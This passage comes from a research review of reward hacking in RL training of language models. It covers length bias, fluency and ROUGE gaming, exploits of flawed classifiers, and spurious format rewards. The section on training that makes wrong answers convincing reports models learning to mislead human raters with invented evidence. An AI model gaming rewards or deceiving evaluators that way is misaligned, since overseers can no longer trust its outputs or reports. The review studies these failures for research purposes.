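The strongest evidence against the benign explanation comes from the Stack dataset. A policy trained with the length-balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 after standard training. The simulated annotators preferred these shorter answers to the standard policy's in 57% of comparisons, despite any bias they had toward length. The standard policy's extra words were therefore not necessary for quality on this dataset. Balancing worked this well on only one of the three datasets, so the result doesn't show that growth in length is always waste.

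On WebGPT, people chose the shorter answer in about 44% of pairs. Such a weak preference for length could justify somewhat longer answers on some questions, but hardly more than doubling the average length.

### Does the optimiser add length of its own?

GRPO's standard formula divides each draft's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If draft $i$ has advantage $A_i$ and length $|o_i|$, then at the start of an update the push on each of its tokens is proportional to

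$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Suppose two bad drafts both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 2,000. Dividing the advantage by length gives −0.002 per token for the short draft and −0.0005 for the long one, so the update discourages each token of the long draft only a quarter as strongly. Among good drafts, the same division reinforces each token of the shorter one more strongly. Bad drafts therefore tend to get longer and good ones shorter.

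If reward and length are unrelated within a group, these two tendencies cancel on average because the group's advantages add up to zero. The division alone then does not increase the average length. But it can still slow the correction of a draft that is bad because it is padded, since the padding weakens the push against each token.

DAPO, a later variant that Jia and colleagues describe, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens with the same advantage get the same push whatever the length of their draft. Liu and colleagues normalised over whole sequences to reduce length-dependent bias. They report more stable training and a better final model, but don't say how much of the improvement came from this change.

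GRPO's division can't explain the growth that Singhal and colleagues observed, because they used PPO. They also trained a policy on a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short and safe. With this reward, PPO didn't make the answers longer. The direction of change therefore seems to depend mainly on the reward. The DPO result is weaker evidence for this, since DPO sums terms over all the tokens in an answer and may affect length itself. None of these experiments changes GRPO's division while keeping the reward fixed, so the division's share of the extra length in Writing-Zero's GRPO run remains unknown.

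### Penalties and limits

Singhal and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, subtracting points for length, along with several other changes to training. The next table shows the average length in tokens and, in brackets, the share of comparisons won against standard PPO. A dash means there is no result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
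| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Penalty for length | — | — | 72 (44%) |
| Leaving long answers out of the updates | 127 (48%) | — | — |
| Reward model with length-balanced data | — | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Reward model with random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

Penalising length directly worked badly. On two datasets the policy could no longer raise its reward, which suggests that it had been doing so mainly by writing longer answers. On RLCD the penalty shortened the answers, but they won only 44% of comparisons. If the annotators favour length, the real loss of quality is smaller than these figures imply, though nobody knows by how much.

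A KL penalty limits length indirectly. Tripling it nearly halved the length of answers on WebGPT but barely changed length on the other two datasets, and it lowered the win rate on all three. Removing the penalty may be worse. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained summarisers with and without it. The summaries were more than four times as long without the penalty, and in comparisons judged by GPT-4, the shorter summaries won by 58% to 42%.

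Park and colleagues had more success with a length penalty in DPO. They subtracted $\alpha$ points per token from the reward, which adds

$$\alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

to the margin that DPO computes between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. When the preferred answer is the longer one, this term already explains part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. When the preferred answer is the shorter one, the policy learns more. Answers became much shorter than with ordinary DPO, and GPT-4's ratings didn't change significantly. Park and colleagues also compared these models with others of the same average length, which they had kept short with a strong KL penalty. The models with the length penalty had win rates close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. A KL penalty discourages useful changes along with the extra length, while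 a length penalty lets the policy change in other ways. These experiments used a model with only 2.8 billion parameters, and DPO draws no new drafts during training, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

A target length range, as in *LongWriter-Zero*, can prevent both runaway growth and collapse in length, though padding still counts towards it. Liu and colleagues added such a range to keep their moderation models from dropping the reasoning. F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.54 for one model and stayed at 0.49 for the other. When they also rewarded reasoning that met a rubric, the scores reached 0.60 and 0.61. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, but the pattern is plausible because a length target can make a model write more without reasoning better.

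### Removing length from the reward model

Since reward models cause much of the growth in length, correcting them should help more than restraining the policy. Length balancing is one attempt, but it discards data. Another is random pairing, which adds data. Singhal and colleagues paired an answer that people had rejected with a preferred answer to a different question, and labelled the rejected answer as better because it was at least on topic. This trains the reward model to favour relevance, which can't be judged from length. On WebGPT the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy rose by one point, and accuracy didn't fall on the other two datasets. Results for the policies trained on these reward models were less consistent. They did well on Stack, but on RLCD their answers were longer than with standard training and lost more often.

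Other methods change the reward model rather than the data. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, a feature that can look like a cause of quality because it is linked to both an answer's content and people's choices. They train two reward models together to predict the human choice from their combined output. The large model receives the unaltered answer, while the small one learns quickly and receives the answer with random noise added, so it should pick up only crude cues such as length. The large model then has less need to learn those cues, and it alone provides the reward for training the policy.

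With Alpaca, a Llama model tuned to follow instructions, standard PPO lengthened answers by 34%, while this method lengthened them by 14%. Human annotators gave the method a 57.5% win rate against standard PPO, counting ties as half a win. That is encouraging because people did the judging, but Shen and colleagues say they evaluated only a limited number of samples and the method may not remove the bias completely. In one of their reward models, the correlation with length fell only from 0.26 to 0.24. The small model also gets no direct information about which cue to absorb, so it could absorb other simple cues that people have good reason to value.

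ODIN explicitly targets length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as giving the reward model two outputs, one for the part of the score that depends on length and one for quality, and measuring the dependence by linear correlation. Zhao and colleagues object that the relationship between length and score isn't linear. In the reward models they examined, scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly among the longest.

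A fixed penalty per token can move a length bias instead of removing it if the reward does not rise evenly with length. Suppose the reward rises by 1 point over the first 200 tokens, regardless of quality, and then stays flat up to 400. A penalty of 0.0025 points per token removes the whole point at 400 tokens, so length gives a 400-token answer no advantage over an empty one. But the penalty removes only half a point at 200 tokens, so a 200-token answer scores half a point more than an equally good 400-token answer.

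Zhao and colleagues therefore train an ordinary reward model, then fit a curve to its scores by training a small network to predict them from length alone. They then train the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the curve is updated as the bias changes. Accuracy fell on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer and rose on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one, for a slight loss overall. That loss doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse at judging quality, because people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs and a model could gain accuracy just by favoring length. The team reports less verbose answers and better results in GPT-4 comparisons corrected for length. They tested the method with best-of-8 and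 DPO, but not with PPO, which they considered too computationally demanding.

All these corrections have the same drawback. If longer answers are somewhat better on average, a reward model whose scores have no relationship with length will underrate them. The right amount of correction also depends on the request, since a penalty that suits a simple factual question would be wrong for a 3,000-word essay. Zhao and colleagues mention a method, ALBM, that addresses this by analysing each prompt and adjusting the reward to it.

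## What happens when fluent, polished style earns more?

A reward that ignores length can still favour documents that merely read well. Fluency can enter a reward in three ways. A language model can score how probable the text is, a program can count the words it shares with a human-written text, or people can judge the style, usually through a reward model.

### Why the most probable text is dull

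The likelihood score is the average log probability per token, so it is highest when every word is easy to predict. Human writing mixes likely words with less likely ones, and a text made only of likely words is very unusual. For comparison, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with an average log probability of $\log 0.6 \approx -0.51$ per toss. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and 40 tails and averages −0.67. A likelihood reward would therefore favour the all-heads sequence, which turns up about once in $10^{22}$ attempts.

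Text that scores well on fluency because its words are predictable is also uninformative. In information theory, a word's negative log probability measures how much it tells a reader who has the same expectations as the model. "The only supplier of valves may leave in March" scores worse than "The company faces several challenges" because the part and the month are hard to guess, but the reader needs those details.

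Repetition raises the average even more, because a language model gives high probability to a sentence that has already appeared twice in the text. Suppose the tokens of a sentence have an average log-probability of −3 the first time and −0.1 in each later copy. Twenty different sentences then average −3, while one sentence written twenty times averages about −0.25. Using the total instead removes this incentive, since every extra token lowers the total, but then very short documents score best. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, note that unreasonably short translations and repetitive texts often have high probabilities.

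A KL penalty also uses the starting model's probabilities, but it doesn't have this problem. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_0(y)\right] + H(\pi)$$

The first term is a likelihood reward, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when its documents are more varied. A policy that maximizes only the likelihood term writes the single most probable document every time. With the entropy term added, the best policy writes exactly as the starting model does, using surprising words just as often.

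### Overlap with a reference text

Older work on summaries and translations rewarded overlap with a human-written reference. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, counts the words or phrases a summary shares with the reference. BLEU does much the same for translations.

One reference summary in a collection of news articles reads "Button denied 100th race start for McLaren after ERS failure" (ERS is the car's energy recovery system). Changing "denied" to "granted" makes the sentence false but keeps nine of its ten words. "A power fault kept the British driver off the grid" is accurate but shares none of them. Word overlap with a reference is therefore a poor measure of any single summary, although it can still rank whole systems reasonably well when they aren't being trained to increase it.

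In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One learned to predict the words of the reference summaries, another used reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and a third combined the two objectives. ROUGE measures the overlap between a generated summary and a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

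| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 39.08 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning alone got the highest scores in the table, but *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that people consistently rated its summaries low for both readability and relevance. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the model's scores out of its comparison because the summaries were hard to read.

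The combined version scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 but produced more readable summaries. Paulus and colleagues added the prediction objective because they expected a language model to capture readability better than ROUGE does. This objective trains the policy to give human-written summaries a higher probability. It doesn't reward the policy for writing the most probable text, so it doesn't encourage dull or repetitive text in the same way.

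The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the networks of 2017 lacked the broad pretraining that makes current models fluent, and most requests for essays or reports don't come with a reference text. But it's an early and clear case of a score meant to measure writing quality going up while the writing got worse.

### Three faults in learned rewards

Learned rewards don't need a reference for each prompt, but they can be wrong in ways that are harder to spot. Pang and colleagues identify three causes. Annotators may mislabel some examples, correct labels may happen to correlate with an irrelevant feature, or the labelled data may not include the kind of text the policy starts to write.

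They first tested all three on Sudoku, where a program can check the true quality of every output. The policy received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. The team trained the classifier on labelled grids and planted a different flaw in this training data each time.

| Flaw in the labelled grids | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward in training | Outputs that were valid |
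|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, carry the label "valid" | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Almost every invalid grid repeats a number in its last row | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, the mislabelled grids made up only 0.05% of a million examples. They were the only grids that ended in 7, so the classifier learned to accept that ending. In a separate check, it approved all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. About 85% of the policy's outputs soon ended in 7. A model that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The errors were too rare to affect imitation much, but reinforcement learning rewarded the policy for reproducing them.

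In the third experiment, the classifier accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, the ending used in training. It accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. The test set couldn't show this failure because all its grids also ended in 1.

Pang and colleagues found the second fault in real translations from Chinese to English. Expert annotators had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation, and a scorer learned to predict which words were free of errors. An ellipsis ("...") is rarely a serious mistake, and the experts had marked 98.3% of them as error-free. With this scorer as the reward, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The BLEU score fell from 23.1 before reinforcement learning to 21.0 or lower in every run.

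In another run the policy settled on the word "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the words in the annotated data and was error-free about 95% of the time. The policy changed a sentence about 66 countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission to say that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". A further run favoured "in accordance with". Banning one phrase would probably not have helped for long, and Pang and colleagues suspect that the policy would find other, more obscure patterns.

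The third fault appeared in German-to-English translation, where the reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Of the 247,157 translations BLEURT was trained on, only 58 were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-word phrases were repeats. For long source texts, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and the least repetitive ones 42.3, so it didn't penalise repetition. During reinforcement learning, both the reward and the repetition rose, and even a strong KL penalty didn't remove the repetition.

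A model that summarised groups of news articles had the opposite problem, and its summaries became too short. Its reward came from a classifier that checked whether a summary was faithful to every article. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but after training, more than 90% of the model's summaries had at most two, which is hardly enough to contradict anything.

Pang and colleagues recommend collecting human ratings of the policy's newest outputs and retraining the reward on them. This addresses the third fault directly but costs money at every round. Their experiments used small, specialised models and show that these failures can happen, but don't measure how often. As with the reward models in *Writing-Zero*, accuracy on held-out data did not reliably predict the results of training: using a classifier with 99.9% accuracy as the reward produced a policy whose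 outputs were mostly wrong.

### How confident wording affects human raters

Collecting more human ratings fixes a reward only if the ratings are accurate, and style affects them too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and poor grammar. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, so a single score can easily miss them.

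The raters also had trouble judging errors separately from general quality. To check their attention, the team sometimes showed them a text written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the raters reported more factual errors in it, presumably because a bad first impression affected the rest of their judgement.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the team found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer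 claims that could be wrong.

Overall scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show the direction of influence, since a good answer may also sound more confident. The team's counts are more reliable than the crowd's, but they aren't independent, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. The team also found fewer factual errors in the complex texts, so at least one feature of style was somewhat informative about accuracy.

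### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

If raters trust confident text too much, a policy trained on their preferences might learn to persuade them of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage and argued for its answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The task used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and a more general one trained on the choices of ordinary chatbot users. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

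The team then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had up to three minutes for each answer and up to ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
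|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of tasks can't explain the change.

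The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. In some, the model defended one option at the start and the other by the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. In one case the model made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became convincing without becoming more polished. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. Raters therefore relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed.

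The raters used all of the three minutes they had for a passage that would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read. People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors. But the time limit is realistic, because most preference data comes from people who spend at most a few minutes on each comparison.

A more serious objection concerns the training code, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86 to 88% of the cut ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check whether it had, so persuasive wording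 was the obvious way to score higher. Members of the original team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper doesn't mention this.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would have been more persuasive. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions.

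The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But it doesn't invalidate the human measurements, since the raters had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a reward can't check facts, which is true of many rewards for long documents, including the one in *LongWriter-Zero*.

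### Jargon and vagueness in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide newer evidence on learned judgements of style in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. To isolate a feature such as jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer with more technical terms, then rewrite the result in plain language. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should affect both. They made 100 such pairs for each feature, and a majority of three people decided which version in each pair was better.

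People preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored it higher in 47.5% of pairs on average. So the reward models failed to penalise jargon as people did, though they didn't favour it outright. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, about as often as random choices would have.

The reward models gave the higher score to vague answers, which touch on many points without explaining any, in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings again differed from people's more than half the time. Three commercial language models used as judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also chose vague answers much more often than people did. In one example, a user asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred the answer that named specific models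 and methods, but the reward model gave a higher score to a list of broad remarks under labels such as "Data Utilization". The labels may have helped raise that score, so vagueness may not be the only cause.

The training data may explain the jargon result. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. An expert's answer is likely to be better and also to contain more technical terms, so jargon correlates with quality in natural data even if it adds nothing. When the rewriting separated jargon from quality, most people preferred the plain version. The same kind of misleading correlation led to ellipses being rewarded in Pang and colleagues' translations.

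Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding comparisons to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had jargon, added jargon to the rejected answer, and kept it labeled as rejected. Fewer than 1,000 such examples lowered the model's disagreement with people over jargon by 17 points, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 31 points. For vagueness, 1,000 examples lowered the disagreement by about 23 points. A reward model trained against jargon, vagueness and length together preferred jargon in just over 23% of pairs, close to the human rate, and lost less than 1% on a general test of reward models.

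The fix works on reward models, but the team didn't train a policy against the fixed models, so we don't know whether documents would improve. The human standard also has limits. The jargon pairs answered everyday questions from chatbot users, and the plain version was meant to be understandable to a non-expert. Readers of a technical report may well want the technical terms. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

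### When fluency is worth rewarding

Readers value fluent prose for good reasons. They can't use a report they can't follow, and bad grammar can change a sentence's meaning or make it unclear. A reward with no check on readability can also let a policy drift into nonsense, as with the summarizers trained on ROUGE and the output about countries that "conduct the evidence". When some drafts are unreadable, fluency is a fairly reliable way to tell good drafts from bad.

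Its usefulness depends on how much the drafts differ. Suppose quality is the sum of fluency and content, which vary independently, and content has a standard deviation of 1. If fluency has a standard deviation of $\sigma_F$, its correlation with quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_F}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + 1}}$$

With $\sigma_F = 1$, the correlation is 0.71. If nearly all drafts are fluent and $\sigma_F$ falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.10 because the drafts barely differ in fluency, even though readers care about it as much as before.

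Errors in the score then also matter more. If the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, real differences in fluency account for 96% of the variation in scores in the first case and 20% in the second. In the second case, the policy learns mostly from the scorer's quirks. For example, *LongWriter-Zero*'s reward model had learned to give higher scores to stock openings and impressive terms.

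In the short texts from models that Hosking and colleagues studied in 2023, fluency errors appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs and had no measurable effect on overall scores. The researchers attribute the lack of effect to the rarity of the errors, and expect that fluency would matter if they were common. Current models are more fluent, though very long documents can break down in ways that short ones don't.

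GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in scale. Four drafts with fluency scores of 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 get exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If fluency has its own advantage, as the writing score does in *LongWriter-Zero*, tiny differences between four readable drafts count as much as the difference between gibberish and good prose. Adding the raw scores before normalising avoids this, as long as the other criteria vary more.

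A simpler option is to reward fluency only up to a threshold, giving full marks to any draft that reads well enough. A draft that lapses into nonsense would still lose points, but when every draft in a group passes, fluency would have no effect on the update. A reward model's bias toward technical terms would also do less damage, because adding them to a draft already above the threshold would not raise its fluency score.

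## What happens when valid format earns more?

A reward for *valid format* depends only on whether a document has the specified tags, parts and layout, which a program can check exactly. *Visual formatting*, such as bold type, bullet points and extra headings, has no such test, and it affects the reward when raters or reward models score a document higher for how it looks.

### Why training rewards format at all

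In mathematical training, a program has to find the model's answer before comparing it with the correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a specified place, such as inside a box. Otherwise, the program can't grade the solution, however good it is.

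DeepSeek gives the model points for enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags, which makes the reasoning easier to study apart from the answer. DeepSeek adds this format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. If each is worth one point, a correct answer without the tags scores the same as a wrong answer with them. The equal weighting doesn't seem to have done much harm, since accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

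However, the tags did not improve readability. The model's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

Format can also distort the evaluation. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that models lose points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, for not boxing their answers. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but boxes only 80% of its answers, right and wrong alike. It scores 48%. Training it to box every answer would raise its score to 60% without improving its mathematics.

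### A perfect format and hardly any correct answers

In a small open experiment from 2026, accuracy collapsed when the model was rewarded for format alone. The experiment compared three rewards, with one training run for each. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with half a billion parameters, on 100 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with eight drafts per problem. The prompt told the model to solve each problem step by step and put the final answer in tags. Every 20 steps, the experiment tested the model on 50 problems.

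| Reward | Valid format, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the text | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 0.3 for format and 0.7 for accuracy | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

By step 20 under the format-only reward, valid format had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The experimenter argues that once nearly all drafts pass, they get equal rewards, which leaves nothing in the update to protect accuracy. This explains why accuracy didn't recover, but not why it fell. A plausible cause is that the policy learned to produce the tags without doing the working, since the working wasn't rewarded.

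The combined reward improved both measures, so rewarding an easy criterion doesn't always keep a model from improving on a hard one. That result and the collapse in accuracy each come from a single run of a very small model, though the collapse is large enough to be more convincing than the smaller differences. Some of the collapse could still come from the measurement, because the program took the last number in the text as the answer and a trained model might have stopped putting its answer last.

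### How a better measure can be a worse reward

The experimenter then compared three ways of extracting an answer. A lenient method accepts the correct number anywhere in the text, another takes the last number, and a strict one reads only the number inside the answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 first agreed with the experimenter's labels on 48 of 50, then identified the real final answer in 500 outputs. The last-number method matched these answers best, with an F1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.938, against 0.813 for the lenient method and 0.473 for the strict one.

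Each method then served as the reward for a new training run. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models in two tests. In the first, the model always picked its most probable next word, and Claude judged the answers to 50 problems. In the second, the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, as it does in training, and a program graded the last number in each answer.

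| Extraction method used as reward | Most probable words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number in tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The model trained on the most faithful measure did worst in the first test, but in the second it came in the middle and beat the untrained model. The 0.14 gap in the first test is only seven problems, so it may be chance. The experimenter suggests that training improved the model's randomly sampled answers on average without protecting its single most probable answer.

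As with the reward models in *Writing-Zero*, a measure's accuracy on existing outputs may not predict how well it works as a reward. The strict method missed 69% of the correct answers, mostly because they had no tags, but a policy can fix this by learning to use the tags. The lenient method gave 30% of its credits to outputs whose final answer was wrong or missing. Over a longer run, a policy could exploit this by listing more numbers.

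A score from the strict method can also exaggerate progress. When this score was the reward, it rose from 0.100 to 0.270 while valid format rose from 0.417 to 0.890, so accuracy among the tagged answers rose only from 24% to 30%. If accuracy had stayed at 24%, the better format alone would have raised the score to about 0.21, accounting for about two thirds of the improvement.

### Why a format reward can raise accuracy

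Several larger experiments found the opposite of the collapse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and rewarded any response containing a boxed expression. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding responses at random added 21.4, and rewarding only certain wrong answers added 24.1.

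A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do better. Shao and colleagues found one likely reason for the improvement. In 65% of its answers, the untrained model used what they call code reasoning, which means it wrote Python code and then predicted the output without being able to run it. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the rewards except the one for correct answers, the share of answers with code was around 90% or higher. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have added about 8 points, more than half of the gain from the format reward.

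To test whether the format reward helped by encouraging the model to use Python, researchers withheld it from any response that contained the word "python". The reward then stopped improving the model. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. Rewarding wrong answers still improved results on MATH-500 without Python, so other behaviors must matter too.

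Random reward favours no particular habit, so its effect needs another explanation. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping of updates. Suppose clipping limits the change in a word's probability to 20% of its starting value in each direction. A word with a probability of 90% can rise only to 100%, an increase of 11%, so the limit never blocks a rise but does block a fall below 72%. For a word with a probability of 10%, the limit blocks both a rise above 12% and a fall below 8%. Random updates can therefore make already likely behaviour more likely. Runs without clipping gave no consistent improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the effect of clipped random rewards mainly as a change in entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are.

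*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from rewarding valid format and moderate length, even with clipping switched off. When only format was rewarded, the model made about 85% of its total improvement in the first 15 steps and then levelled off.

Their figures also suggest that much of this improvement came from making answers easier to extract. Before training, 87.3% of the model's answers on MATH-500 had a valid format and 61.7% were correct. After training that rewarded only format, 96.3% were valid and 70.1% were correct. Assuming all invalid answers were marked wrong, accuracy among the valid ones rose only from 71% to 73%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 78%.

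### Where the result doesn't hold

Other model families benefited much less. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models also gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, although it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The format reward lowered its accuracy, but the same reward with Python barred raised it by 8.9 points. The effect of the format reward thus depended on the model's habit of writing code, which is unrelated to format.

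Xin and colleagues saw gains on a Llama model that had extra mathematical training. Its average over three benchmarks rose from 18.7 to 30.4 with a format reward and to 38.7 with a reward for correct answers. They expect little benefit when the starting model is weak, which fits the collapse of the half-billion-parameter model. The experiments also differed in the data, the prompt and the required format, so model size may not explain the different results.

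Contamination is another possible cause, since Qwen models may have seen some benchmark problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines spurious rewards for this reason, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that they trigger a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all the gains, though. On three benchmarks that Xin and colleagues consider uncontaminated, the format reward raised the average from 5.2 to 14.6.

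The starting scores are also unreliable. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that some reported gains from reinforcement learning were measured against baselines that were too low. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, changing the prompt to one unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%. A format reward that adds 13.8 points may therefore only recover performance lost to a poor prompt.

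Rewarding valid format looks less promising for documents than for mathematics. A mathematics model may reach the right answer but fail to present it properly, in which case better format reveals an ability the model already has. In a market report, correct headings don't fix a wrong estimate.

### Bold type and bullet points

Visual formatting affects the reward when the people or models judging responses prefer it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of responses that were identical except that one kind of formatting had been removed from one response in each pair. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. One open reward model, ArmoRM, preferred bold type in 98% of pairs but was almost neutral about lists, at 50.5%. Another preferred bold type in only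 37.5% of pairs, so the bias varies widely between models.

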